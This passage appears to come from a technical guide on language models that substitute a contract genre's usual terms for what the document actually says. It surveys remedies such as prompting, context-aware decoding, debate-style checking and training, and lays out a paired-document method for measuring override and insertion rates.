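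*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search a legal database and cite it. The test used more than 200 legal research questions, but it didn't concern contracts, and the products didn't have to quote before answering. They made false statements, or wrongly claimed a source's support, in 17 to 33 percent of their answers. One product attributed a statement to a paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. If it had been required to quote the paragraph first, there would have been no text to copy. The products have probably changed since, so these rates are a poor guide to the current versions.

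### When the clause does not exist

The example licence has no clause on termination for convenience, so there is no passage to quote. The string match still helps, because it rejects any clause that the model invents. The greater risk is that the model quotes a real clause about something else, such as termination for breach, which passes the match. The fifth step has to catch this by checking whether the quoted clause lets the licensee end the licence without a reason.

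If no suitable quote survives, the system should report that it found no clause. This differs from being unsure, because a careful reader of the whole licence can be quite certain that a clause is missing. GopherCite could handle uncertainty by declining the questions on which its answers scored lowest. On factual questions, declining about a third raised the share of good answers from 80 to 90 percent.

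The added step is a second search of the full text using different words, such as "without cause" and "at any time" as well as "convenience". In the earlier calculation for automatic renewal, when a search that misses one clause in ten found nothing, there was a 60 percent chance that the clause was absent. If a second search independently misses one in ten, both searches will miss the clause in about 9 of 1,000 agreements, while 130 agreements lack it. When neither search finds the clause, the chance that it is absent is therefore 130 in 139, or 94 percent.

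Two searches by the same model will tend to miss the same clauses, which reduces the gain from the second search. It also requires another pass through the whole contract for every clause that the first search doesn't find. Testers should also score absent clauses separately. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) does this for a contract-extraction model, because a single overall score can hide how often a system answers when it should return nothing.

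### When the exception is three pages later

Suppose the model quotes "The licensee must keep the licensor's information confidential", but the document makes an exception for security flaws three pages later. If the model then answers that the licensee may not warn its customers about a flaw, the answer is wrong, even though the quotation is exact, supports the answer and passes every check.

The added step has to look for text that would defeat the claim. A second search like the one by Zhang and colleagues wouldn't help, because it looks for text that supports the claim. The system can search for the subject of the question ("security", "customers"), for references to the quoted clause by number, and for phrases such as "except", "subject to" and "notwithstanding". It then adds any relevant passage to those it has already copied and answers again.

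These phrases occur throughout most contracts, so the search returns many passages that a model or a person has to sort. Keeping too many of these passages puts ordinary clauses back in the prompt and undoes part of the benefit of the fourth step, but keeping too few risks losing the exception again. When the stakes are high, reading a few irrelevant clauses is probably better than risking a missed exception.

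### When a definition changes the meaning

A definition elsewhere in the document can also change what an exact quotation means. If a schedule defines "annual fees" as the fees for the first year, excluding support, a cap of three times the annual fees may be well below £300,000. An answer of £300,000 would then be wrong, even if the model quoted the clause exactly and correctly reported the cap as "three times" the annual fees.

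The system therefore has to look up each defined term in the quotation, copy its definition, and do the same for any defined terms in that definition. The system in *Every Edge Needs a Quote* does something similar. When a quotation doesn't name both the organisation and the software, a separate model call uses the page to work out what a word such as "we" refers to. If it can't, the system discards the finding.

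Each definition lookup takes another search and often another model call, and the extra text can cause errors. When Wu and Xiao added definitions, some of GPT-5.6-terra's correct answers became wrong. A system could limit these errors by answering both with and without the definitions and sending any disagreement to a person, but every question that involves a defined term would then need two answers.

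## Prompts, decoding, second checks and training as remedies

A model can copy the right clause and still give the usual answer. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the instructions, changing how the model picks each token, reviewing the finished answer, or training the model differently. Researchers have tested some prompts and one review procedure on contracts. They tested the other remedies mostly on trivia questions with altered answers, so those results are only indirect evidence about template override.

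### Telling the model to use the text

The easiest remedy is to reword the question. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a GPT-3.5 model passages in which they had swapped the true answer for a false one. They kept only questions the model could answer correctly without a passage. In one version, they attributed the passage to a man called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They also tried adding up to 16 solved examples. The figures are memorization ratios, so lower is better.

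| Question | No examples | Examples with true answers | Examples with altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| With "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| About Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| About Bob's opinion, with an instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The researchers reasoned that a factual question usually has one answer, which a model may already have learned, whereas the answer to a question about Bob's opinion depends on Bob. "How much can a licensee recover if the software fails?" sounds like a question about licences in general. "What limit does this licence put on the licensor's liability?" is closer to the question about Bob, because the answer depends on the particular licence.

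Examples with true answers made the model worse, probably because in those examples, recalling the answer worked as well as reading the passage. A developer who illustrates a prompt with five licences that all have a twelve-month cap risks the same effect. Some of the examples should have unusual caps, but not all of them, or the model may learn to avoid the usual value even where the licence states it.

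Instructions seem to help newer models less, as the prompts for these models usually tell them to use the text already. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested six open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. They replaced "Answer the question using the passage" with a stricter instruction to follow the passage even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge. The average score rose from 56.9 to 60.3 on passages with swapped names and from 63.6 to 64.8 on multiple-choice questions about false passages.

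Stricter prompt wording hardly helped on real contract clauses. Roegiest and Chitta told GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to be precise and to use no inferred or implied information. On the question about a change of control, GPT-4o's share of exactly right answers rose from 47 to 49 percent, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 55 to 41 percent. The shares rose to 57 and 66 percent when the model first summarised the clause, with the answer options in view, and then chose an answer from the summary. This procedure didn't improve the share on the question about assignment.

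They also tried asking for each party's requirements, obligations and duties on a change of control. GPT-4 Turbo's exact matches dropped by 16 points, and the model inferred many obligations that the clause didn't state. A prompt with a space for every party's duties seems to lead the model to fill each one, which makes insertions likely.

### Telling the model that it may decline

Telling a model to answer "I don't know" when the text lacks the answer should reduce insertions, but models often ignore this instruction. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) paired each question with a text that contains the answer and a nearly identical text that lacks the key information. They told 39 open-weight models to use only the text and not to guess. Of these, 35 gave unsupported answers substantially more often than they refused unnecessarily.

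Gemma 4 31B, one of the better models, answered 23.0 percent of the questions whose text lacked the answer and declined 7.5 percent of those whose text contained it. Qwen3.6-27B gave unsupported answers 27.9 percent of the time with its reasoning mode off and 56.6 percent with it on. Reasoning also raised the rate of unsupported answers for most of the other Qwen models, though not for Qwen3.5-9B.

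Some of the unsupported answers were correct, so the models had probably recalled them from training. Within most model families, larger models did this more often. A model makes a similar error when it reports that a licence has a termination clause because most licences do, but in that case the answer is false.

A stricter instruction can also stop a model from reporting what is on the page. In the MISLEADQA experiments, Wang and colleagues told six models to answer only from text that applied to the question, and to abstain if there was none or the texts conflicted. When the only text was about the wrong year, place or person, the share of answers that repeated the value in that text roughly halved, to 15.1 percent, and abstentions rose from 12.2 to 77.9 percent. But when the models had only the right text, their accuracy fell from 98.7 to 91.3 percent. A contract reviewer would have to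 weigh having fewer invented clauses against missing more real ones.

### Asking for the usual term first

The model could also be asked to state the usual term and then explain how this contract differs. The comparison might bring out an exception that a plain question would not. This approach resembles the "pointer plus tag" account of human memory.

None of the prompting experiments above tested this order, and there is good reason to think it could strengthen the template's influence on the answer. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, all five models followed a false sentence about a well-known fact less often if they had first answered from their own knowledge. The effect may be weaker for a statement about licences in general, but the model could still copy the words "twelve months' fees" from the prompt.

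The reverse order avoids most of that risk. The model first quotes and reports the clause, then judges in response to a separate prompt whether the reported term is unusual. A tester could run both orders on the same atypical clauses and count how often the usual value appears in the answer.

### Subtracting what the model would have said anyway

Decoding is the step in which software turns the model's scores into a choice of token. *Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, changes that step without retraining the model. At each token, the software runs the model once with the document and once without it, then draws the token from

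softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | c, x) − α · logit(y | x)]

In this formula, c is the document, x is the question together with the answer so far, and y is a candidate token. Softmax converts logits into probabilities, as described earlier. α sets the strength of the correction, and when it is zero the model decodes as usual. Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for texts that contradict the model's knowledge and 0.5 for summaries.

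Suppose the model has written "The cap is" and the only candidates are "one" and "three" times the annual fees. With invented logits and α = 1, the step looks like this:

| Run | Logit of "one" | Logit of "three" | Probability of "three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the licence | 3.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Without the licence | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Combined | 2 × 3.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 | 88% |

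The licence made "three" more likely and "one" less likely, but "one" was still the likelier answer. The formula doubles the effect of the licence, which makes "three" likelier than "one". With α = 0.5, the probability of "three" would be 68 percent.

The early gains were large for LLaMA-30B, which went from 9.6 to 37.7 percent correct on passages with swapped names. FLAN-T5 11B, which already used the text well, gained only 4.1 points on those passages and lost 3.0 points on the unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's earlier training on the same question set.

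### The genre stays in the document

In the worked step, the run without the licence already strongly favoured "one", which would be realistic if the question mentioned a software licence. If the question is only "What is the cap?", it gives the model little information about the kind of document, and the logits might be 1.2 for "one" and 1.0 for "three".

The combined logits are then 4.8 for "one" and 4.0 for "three", so the correction lowers the probability of "three", the correct answer, from 38 to 31 percent. The licence's ordinary clauses support "one" because they identify its genre. In this example, the whole document raises the logit of "one" by 1.8 and that of "three" by 1.5, and the formula amplifies both increases.

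A better comparison would be the same licence without its liability clause. Both runs would then contain the same evidence of genre, so the subtraction would isolate the effect of the clause. But the software would have to find the clause to remove it, and if it could do that, it could quote the clause directly.

Lee, Park and Lim tested a similar approach. They compared the normal prompt with two others. One replaced the right passage with a passage from another question, and the other told the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Their own method subtracts the model's outputs under both of these prompts, each with its own strength. The scores are averages over six models.

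| What the method subtracts | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| The answer to the question alone | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| The answer with another passage | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| The answer under the opposite instruction | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| The last two, with separate strengths | 67.4 | 75.5 |

The substitute passages came from other trivia questions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with two licences. Subtracting the effect of a second licence would cancel much of the genre's influence, but that licence would also have its own cap. If that cap were one times the fees, the subtraction would make the model less likely to answer "one", even where the first licence states the same cap.

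Context-aware decoding, which subtracts the model's scores for the question alone, gave the largest gain on altered passages but a loss on ordinary ones. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the passage correctly dates a US Olympic hockey win to 1960. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with normal decoding but "not provided" with context-aware decoding. 1960 already scored high without the passage, so the passage raised its score only slightly, and the method boosts an answer only by as much as the passage raises its score.

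The same error could affect default terms. If context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on atypical terms and lost 2.1 on default ones, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 21 percent of the terms were atypical. In Common Paper's agreements, where 4 percent of caps are unusual, it would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, while Lee and colleagues' method would raise it by about 1.1. These figures assume that gains on trivia carry over to contracts, which nobody has shown. A user may accept a few more errors on ordinary caps to catch an unusual one, since those errors produce unexpected values, which a reviewer is more likely to notice.

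### Decoders that decide when to correct

Other variants try to apply a correction only when the document and the model conflict. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) presents a method that uses the model's attention to estimate how severe a conflict is and adjusts the correction to match.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) uses a simpler rule. The software runs the model with and without the document. If the two runs give similar probabilities and the run without the document is confident, the software keeps that run's answer. Otherwise it uses the run with the document. It applies a contrastive correction only when the run with the document is unsure, and this was rarely needed.

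The rule was meant to stop irrelevant passages from spoiling answers the model already had right, but it can preserve errors about contracts. If a model overlooks the licence's exception for security flaws, its answers with and without the licence will be almost the same, so the software will treat them as being in harmless agreement and keep the genre's answer. A decoder can amplify a clause's weak effect on the scores, but it can't help if the clause had no effect on them.

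All these methods need the model's scores for its candidate tokens. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run them on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because the commercial service didn't provide the scores. The methods also require more computation. Lee and colleagues' version runs three prompts in parallel and takes 3.1 times as long as normal decoding.

### Asking a second model to object

Customers of commercial models can still have one model check another's work. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli built a debate around clauses that Gemma 4 26B had extracted from 120 contracts. The same model family member then reviewed its own extractions in several roles:

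1. A Skeptic challenges the extraction with questions suited to the type of clause. For a number, it asks whether the exact value is in the contract or is only a common one. For an obligation, it asks about missing exceptions and conditions.
2. A Supporter defends the extraction using only exact quotations. If the Skeptic finds that the model extracted the wrong clause, the system repeats the extraction once.
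3. An Arbiter steps in if the two still disagree after two rounds.
4. A Verifier searches the contract independently.
5. A Judge decides. It can add a clause only if the debate and the Verifier both support it, and it can't delete a clause that the Verifier has found.

The number of reported clauses that the experts had marked as absent fell from 524 to 287, or from about 4.4 to 2.4 per contract. The share of real clauses the system missed also fell slightly, from 15.8 to 14.4 percent, so the improvement didn't come from the system becoming too cautious. But the number of clauses with wrong content fell only from 642 to 641.

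Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute this result to the learned expectations that the Skeptic and the extractor share. If both are biased toward a twelve-month cap, neither is likely to challenge one. The Skeptic and Supporter ended in agreement 99.94 percent of the time, which is consistent with this explanation. But as discussed earlier, many of the "wrong" extractions may have been correct text that the experts hadn't marked, and no debate could fix those. The procedure also repeated an extraction only when the model had found the wrong clause, so there was little opportunity to correct the wording when the clause was right.

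The experiment consisted of one run with one model and included no comparison with a debate that used general questions. The results therefore show that the whole procedure removed many unsupported clauses, but not which part of it did so.

A checker from another company would be more independent, but perhaps not by much. In Arbel and Hoffman's tests, where the clause was hidden from the models, the correlation between models' errors implies that when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if their errors were independent. Models that can read the clause should do better. For checking a number, a plain string search is safer still, because its result doesn't depend on what liability caps usually are.

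### Training on texts that contradict the model

A developer with access to the weights can train a model to prefer the text. *Context-DPO* (2024) describes a method that uses pairs of answers to questions about altered passages. The preferred answer reasons from the altered facts and the rejected one from the real facts, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. For a licence that sets a cap of three times the annual fees, a developer could use "three times the annual fees" as the preferred answer and "one times the annual fees" as the rejected one.

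However, if every training text contains an answer, the model never learns what to do when a clause is missing. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a wider mix of artificial tasks, with texts that state the answer plainly, require reasoning, are inconsistent, or contradict common sense.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the paired texts described above, trained models to distinguish a complete text from an incomplete one. Their reinforcement learning used these rewards:

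| Text | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks the answer | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A correct answer from memory loses a point when the text doesn't support it, which is the right incentive for contracts. But the rewards also favour a wrong answer over an unnecessary refusal. If the estimated chance that the text contains the answer is 70 percent, the expected score is −0.3 points for a wrong answer and −0.4 for declining. For a liability cap, where a wrong figure may do more harm than no figure, a developer should probably penalise wrong answers more heavily.

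The choice of training texts mattered a lot. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B either on complete and incomplete versions of each text, or on complete texts from one collection and incomplete texts from another. One collection had simple questions, and the other had questions that required several facts.

| Training | Unsupported answers, several facts | Unsupported answers, simple | Unnecessary refusals, several facts | Unnecessary refusals, simple |
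|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 45.4% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Both versions of each text | 18.1% | 13.7% | 10.6% | 7.7% |
| Complete texts with several facts, incomplete simple texts | 63.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 61.7% |

In the last row, the model had learned to answer one kind of question and refuse the other, almost regardless of the text. A developer could easily repeat this mistake by training on complete non-disclosure agreements and incomplete software licences. The model would then learn a new genre prior that licences don't address the point in question.

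The balance between complete and incomplete texts also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models only on complete texts, both answered every question whose text lacked the answer. Training only on incomplete texts made models refuse too often. An even mix worked best and had little effect on general abilities such as mathematics.

Training on both versions also helped on passages with facts altered to contradict real-world knowledge, although the training set had none. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these passages rose from 29.6 to 47.0 percent. That is still less than half, so a model that learns when to decline still needs training on atypical terms.

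### When the supplied text is wrong

A model that always follows its text will repeat the text's errors. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that methods designed to follow the context, including contrastive decoding, perform very poorly when the context is wrong. Its own method, intended for systems whose documents may be unreliable, gives the model's own knowledge some weight in the answer.

If a model lets its expectations override the text when asked what a contract provides, it is answering from the template again. A contract can't be wrong about its own terms, but the user's copy may be an old draft, a version that was later amended, or a scan that turned a 3 into an 8. In the last case, a faithful model would report a cap of eight times the fees. It is safer for the model to report the figure as it appears and use its expectations only to add a separate warning that the figure is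 unusual, so that a person can check the signed copy.

### Matching the remedy to the error

When a model substitutes the genre's usual value for the one in the document, software can check the value it reports. For a commercial model, the most promising combination is to ask about the particular licence, include examples with both usual and unusual caps, and have a program compare the reported number with the quoted clause. The debate results give little reason to expect a second opinion to help much. If the developer controls the model, training on altered terms addresses the cause more directly than decoding methods do, because those may amplify the genre's influence along with the clause's.

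Second checks are better suited to insertions, because a checker can ask for the supporting passage and reject the claim if there is none. The original question should also offer "the licence does not address this" as an answer. Training on matched contracts with and without a clause should help too, if both versions come from the same genre.

The evidence for remedies is weakest for omissions. An instruction to use only the document doesn't help much, because a model that reports the confidentiality rule without its exception has used only the document. Training on altered values doesn't reward the model for keeping exceptions either. In the debate experiment, Gemma's errors on obligation clauses shifted from a slight tendency to drop conditions to near balance (from −0.078 to −0.014 on the direction index). This small shift is the only result here that points to a remedy. It suggests asking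 which exceptions and conditions apply to a rule, in a separate question after the model has reported the rule. To train a model to keep exceptions, a developer would need pairs of contracts that differ only in an exception, with questions whose answers depend on it.

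## Testing a system with paired documents

None of the published error rates on contracts isolates template override. Anyone who can run a system can measure it by changing only one term in a real contract and checking whether the answer changes too.

### Three versions of one contract

The example licence would have these versions:

| Version | Clause on liability | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | "may not exceed one times the annual fees" | One times |
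| Atypical | "may not exceed three times the annual fees" | Three times |
| Absent | None | The licence sets no cap |

The tester asks the same question about each version, for example "What limit, if any, does this licence put on the licensor's liability, as a multiple of the annual fees?" The tester starts a new conversation for each version, because an earlier answer in the prompt can affect the next one.

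The format of the request has to stay the same too. In the tests on non-disclosure agreements, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to label 17 statements about each agreement. When one particular statement came last in the requested order instead of first, the model changed its answer on that statement in 14 of 90 cases, and its accuracy dropped by 11 points. The effect of a format change could therefore be mistaken for a large template effect.

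In a fourth run, the tester withholds the contract and asks what such a licence probably provides, much as Arbel and Hoffman did. This shows which term the model gives without the document, which may differ from the most common one in market surveys. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) explains that the memorization ratio is uninformative when a model may not have learned the original answer. Similarly, if a model would not have given the default term without the contract, its failure to report that term is no evidence of careful reading. The tester should therefore also compute the results for only the contracts where the model gave the default term in this run.

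Some of the original contracts should contain the default term and others an atypical one. If all the originals contain the default term, every atypical version will be an edited text, and clumsy editing could explain any difference in accuracy between the versions.

### What to count

The first measure is accuracy on each version. The others are

accuracy gap = accuracy on default versions − accuracy on atypical versions

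override rate = atypical versions answered with the default term / all atypical versions

insertion rate = absent versions answered with a clause / all absent versions

The override rate is the share of all unusual terms that the system replaces with the usual term. Its denominator includes answers that match neither term, which the memorization ratio excludes.

A system that always answers "no clause" would have an insertion rate of zero, so the tester should also count how often the system gives that answer when the document contains one.

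A pair of documents can test for omissions if the versions differ in a condition instead of a value. In the default version, the licensee must keep all the licensor's information confidential. The atypical version adds the exception for security flaws. If the system reads the atypical version and answers that the licensee may not warn its customers about a security flaw, it has dropped the exception, and the answer counts as an override.

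### A worked example

Suppose a tester makes three versions of each of 200 contracts and gets these invented results:

| Answer | Default versions | Atypical versions | Absent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 194 | 170 | 182 |
| Wrong, gives the default term | – | 24 | 15 |
| Wrong, gives something else | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Accuracy is 97 percent on the default versions and 85 percent on the atypical ones, so the gap is 12 points. The override rate is 24 in 200, or 12 percent, and the insertion rate is 18 in 200, or 9 percent.

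*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that calculates the uncertainty in such figures. One of its methods, the Wilson interval, gives 95 percent intervals of about 8 to 17 percent for the override rate and 6 to 14 percent for the insertion rate.

The gap and the override rate are both 12 here only because the other errors cancel out:

accuracy gap = override rate + other errors on atypical versions − errors on default versions = 12 + 3 − 3

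Suppose a second system also makes 30 errors on the atypical versions, but only four of those wrong answers give the default term. Its accuracy gap is still 12 points, while its override rate is 2 percent. This system mostly misreads unusual clauses, so it may need better passages or simpler questions, whereas the first needs a remedy that stops it from answering from the template. The direction index separates added conditions from missing ones for the same reason.

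Some of the 24 overrides could be ordinary misreadings that happen to produce the default value. But if the system were only confusing "one" with "three", it should misread each as the other about equally often. The system made only six errors of any kind in the default versions, so most of the 24 need another explanation.

### A significance test on the pairs

The default and atypical versions of a contract have the same length, drafting style and scanning errors, so each contract serves as its own control. McNemar's test uses this pairing and is calculated only from the pairs in which the system answered exactly one version correctly.

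Suppose the system got both versions wrong for two of the 200 contracts. It was then right only on the default version for 28 contracts, and only on the atypical version for 4. If the two versions were equally hard, the system would be equally likely to fail on either one in each of these 32 pairs. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 4 would then be about 1 in 50,000.

The accuracy figures alone don't show how many contracts the system got wrong in both versions. In this example, that number must be between zero and six, and the probability is below 1 in 14,000 for all of those values. Zahraei and colleagues used the same test on their paired reports, and a split of 70 to 35 was enough to confirm a gap of less than four points.

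The test shows only that the system does worse on atypical versions. The count of default answers is still necessary to show why.

Several questions about one contract don't count as several independent pairs, because a system that struggles with a contract may get all of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error three times as large. If the answers about each contract were always all right or all wrong, 200 pairs from 20 contracts would count as only 20 independent pairs. Repeated runs of the same question aren't independent either, so the tester should average them within each contract first.

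The interval of 8 to 17 percent also assumes that the 200 contracts are a fair sample of some larger group. If they are all American software licences, the result may not hold for leases. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes this kind of estimate, which covers similar questions in general, from one that measures accuracy only on a fixed set of questions.

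Someone testing a remedy should compare the answers for each contract as well as the totals. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 4B the other 16 statements along with the one it had to judge, nine of its 90 answers changed. Four became right and four became wrong, so its accuracy stayed the same. A remedy could similarly prevent some overrides and cause others.

### What PFaithBench measures

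The closest published design is PFaithBench (October 2026), a set of 3,344 pairs of complete and incomplete texts. Zhang and colleagues (a different team) used it in the tests of unsupported answers described earlier. For questions that require several facts, the researchers replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one. For the others, they had Qwen3-32B remove the key information or make it vague, and two postgraduate students checked the results and kept 76 to 79 percent of them.

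The strictest score counts a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly from the complete text and declines to answer from the incomplete one. A model can't do well on this score by always answering or always declining. Gemma 4 31B got 57.6 percent of the pairs right on average.

The same design would work for insertions in contracts, with "no such clause" in place of "I don't know". But testing for substitution requires two complete texts with different terms, rather than one complete text and one incomplete one.

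One part of PFaithBench does have such texts. For 791 questions, it includes one passage with the real fact and another with an altered fact, which roughly correspond to the default and atypical versions. Gemma 4 31B answered 85.5 percent correctly from the real passages but only 42.1 percent from the altered ones. It declined to answer only slightly more often on the altered passages, so its wrong answers rose from about 6 to 45 percent. Many of these wrong answers probably gave the real fact, but PFaithBench gives all wrong answers the same label, so nobody can calculate an override rate from the published scores.

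Its measure of answers recalled from training has a similar gap. It counts cases where the model gives the reference answer even though the text lacks it. For the altered passages, the reference answer is false, so a model that recalls the real fact is marked wrong and not counted as recalling it. One Llama 3.1 8B model, which the researchers had trained only on complete texts, gave the reference answer for 30.0 percent of the incomplete real passages and 1.8 percent of the incomplete altered ones, but it may have relied on memory just as much in both cases.

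If a tester deletes a liability cap of three times the fees from a signed licence, a model that inserts a cap anyway will probably give the usual one. Checking the answers only for "three times" would miss that insertion.

### Leftover text

After a tester changes the liability clause, the old figure may remain on a cover page or in a clause on insurance. If the tester deletes the clause, a phrase such as "subject to the limit in clause 12" may still imply that a cap exists. A system that answers from this leftover text is using the document rather than the genre template.

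The tester should search each version for the old value, the clause number and any related definitions, and change whatever depends on the edited term. Ordinary clauses that fit both values should stay, because rewriting them to suit the unusual cap would probably hide some overrides.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted contradictions in contracts, but a tester could use their checks to reject contradictory edits. They had a Gemini model compare each edit with the original text and related clauses. Three language-technology researchers then reviewed a quarter of the data and confirmed 98.6 percent of the contradictions. Showing the checker the edit is important because a model asked about a whole contract may also flag unaltered contracts.

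### Graders that expect the usual answer

Testers often use a language model to grade answers, and the model's own knowledge can distort the grades, as with GPT-4o and the toothache question. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, then swapped the reference for a different one. The models only had to decide whether the answer matched the reference.

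Randomly swapping the references for science questions cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, but GPT-5's only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. Across the models, the drop was especially large when the answer matched the swapped reference and should have been accepted. It almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the grader's belief. More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

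This also casts some doubt on the PFaithBench result for altered facts, because its grader was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On one trivia set, Lee and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model of that size fell from 98.5 to 69.7 percent with random swaps, and from 95.7 to 89.9 percent with plausible swaps, which are probably closer to unusual contract terms. PFaithBench's grader was instructed to accept the reference even when it is counterfactual, but some of Gemma's 45 percent may still be correct answers that the grader rejected.

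In a contract test, this bias could widen the accuracy gap even if no override occurred. A program can avoid this by comparing the reported multiple with the one in the contract. For conditions that the system paraphrases, a person should read every answer marked wrong on the atypical versions (only 30 in the worked example) and a sample of those marked right.

### Contracts the model already knows

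A model may have memorized the terms of a public contract during training. Suppose the signed contract set a cap of one times the fees, and the tester changed it to three. If the system answers "one times", the answer may come from the original contract rather than from what is typical of the genre.

Contracts that originally had the unusual cap help to separate the two explanations. A model relying on memory of such a contract would tend to answer "three times", while one relying on the template would still tend to answer "one times". The tester can calculate the override rate separately for original and edited atypical terms. A much higher rate on the edited ones suggests that memory or poor editing caused some of the errors.

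Private contracts avoid most of this problem. Public contracts filed after the model's training ended are the next best choice.

### Too few unusual terms

A tester might collect 200 signed agreements instead of editing documents. If 4 percent have an unusual cap, as in Common Paper's data, the sample will contain about eight. A system with an override rate of 12 percent would have a 36 percent chance of making no overrides on those eight. Its overall accuracy would be about 96.5 percent, barely below the 97 percent it scores on default terms.

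Paired versions solve this problem, but the choice of atypical terms still matters because some are much easier to predict from the rest of the contract. A test set should include both kinds, with results reported separately. Otherwise, good results on the predictable terms will hide any poor results on the others.

Comparing two systems requires more contracts than testing one. Suppose a remedy lowers the override rate from 12 to 6 percent. A tester would need about 350 atypical versions per system for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, according to the standard formula for two separate samples. Running both systems on the same contracts usually reduces that number, because the systems tend to fail on the same ones.
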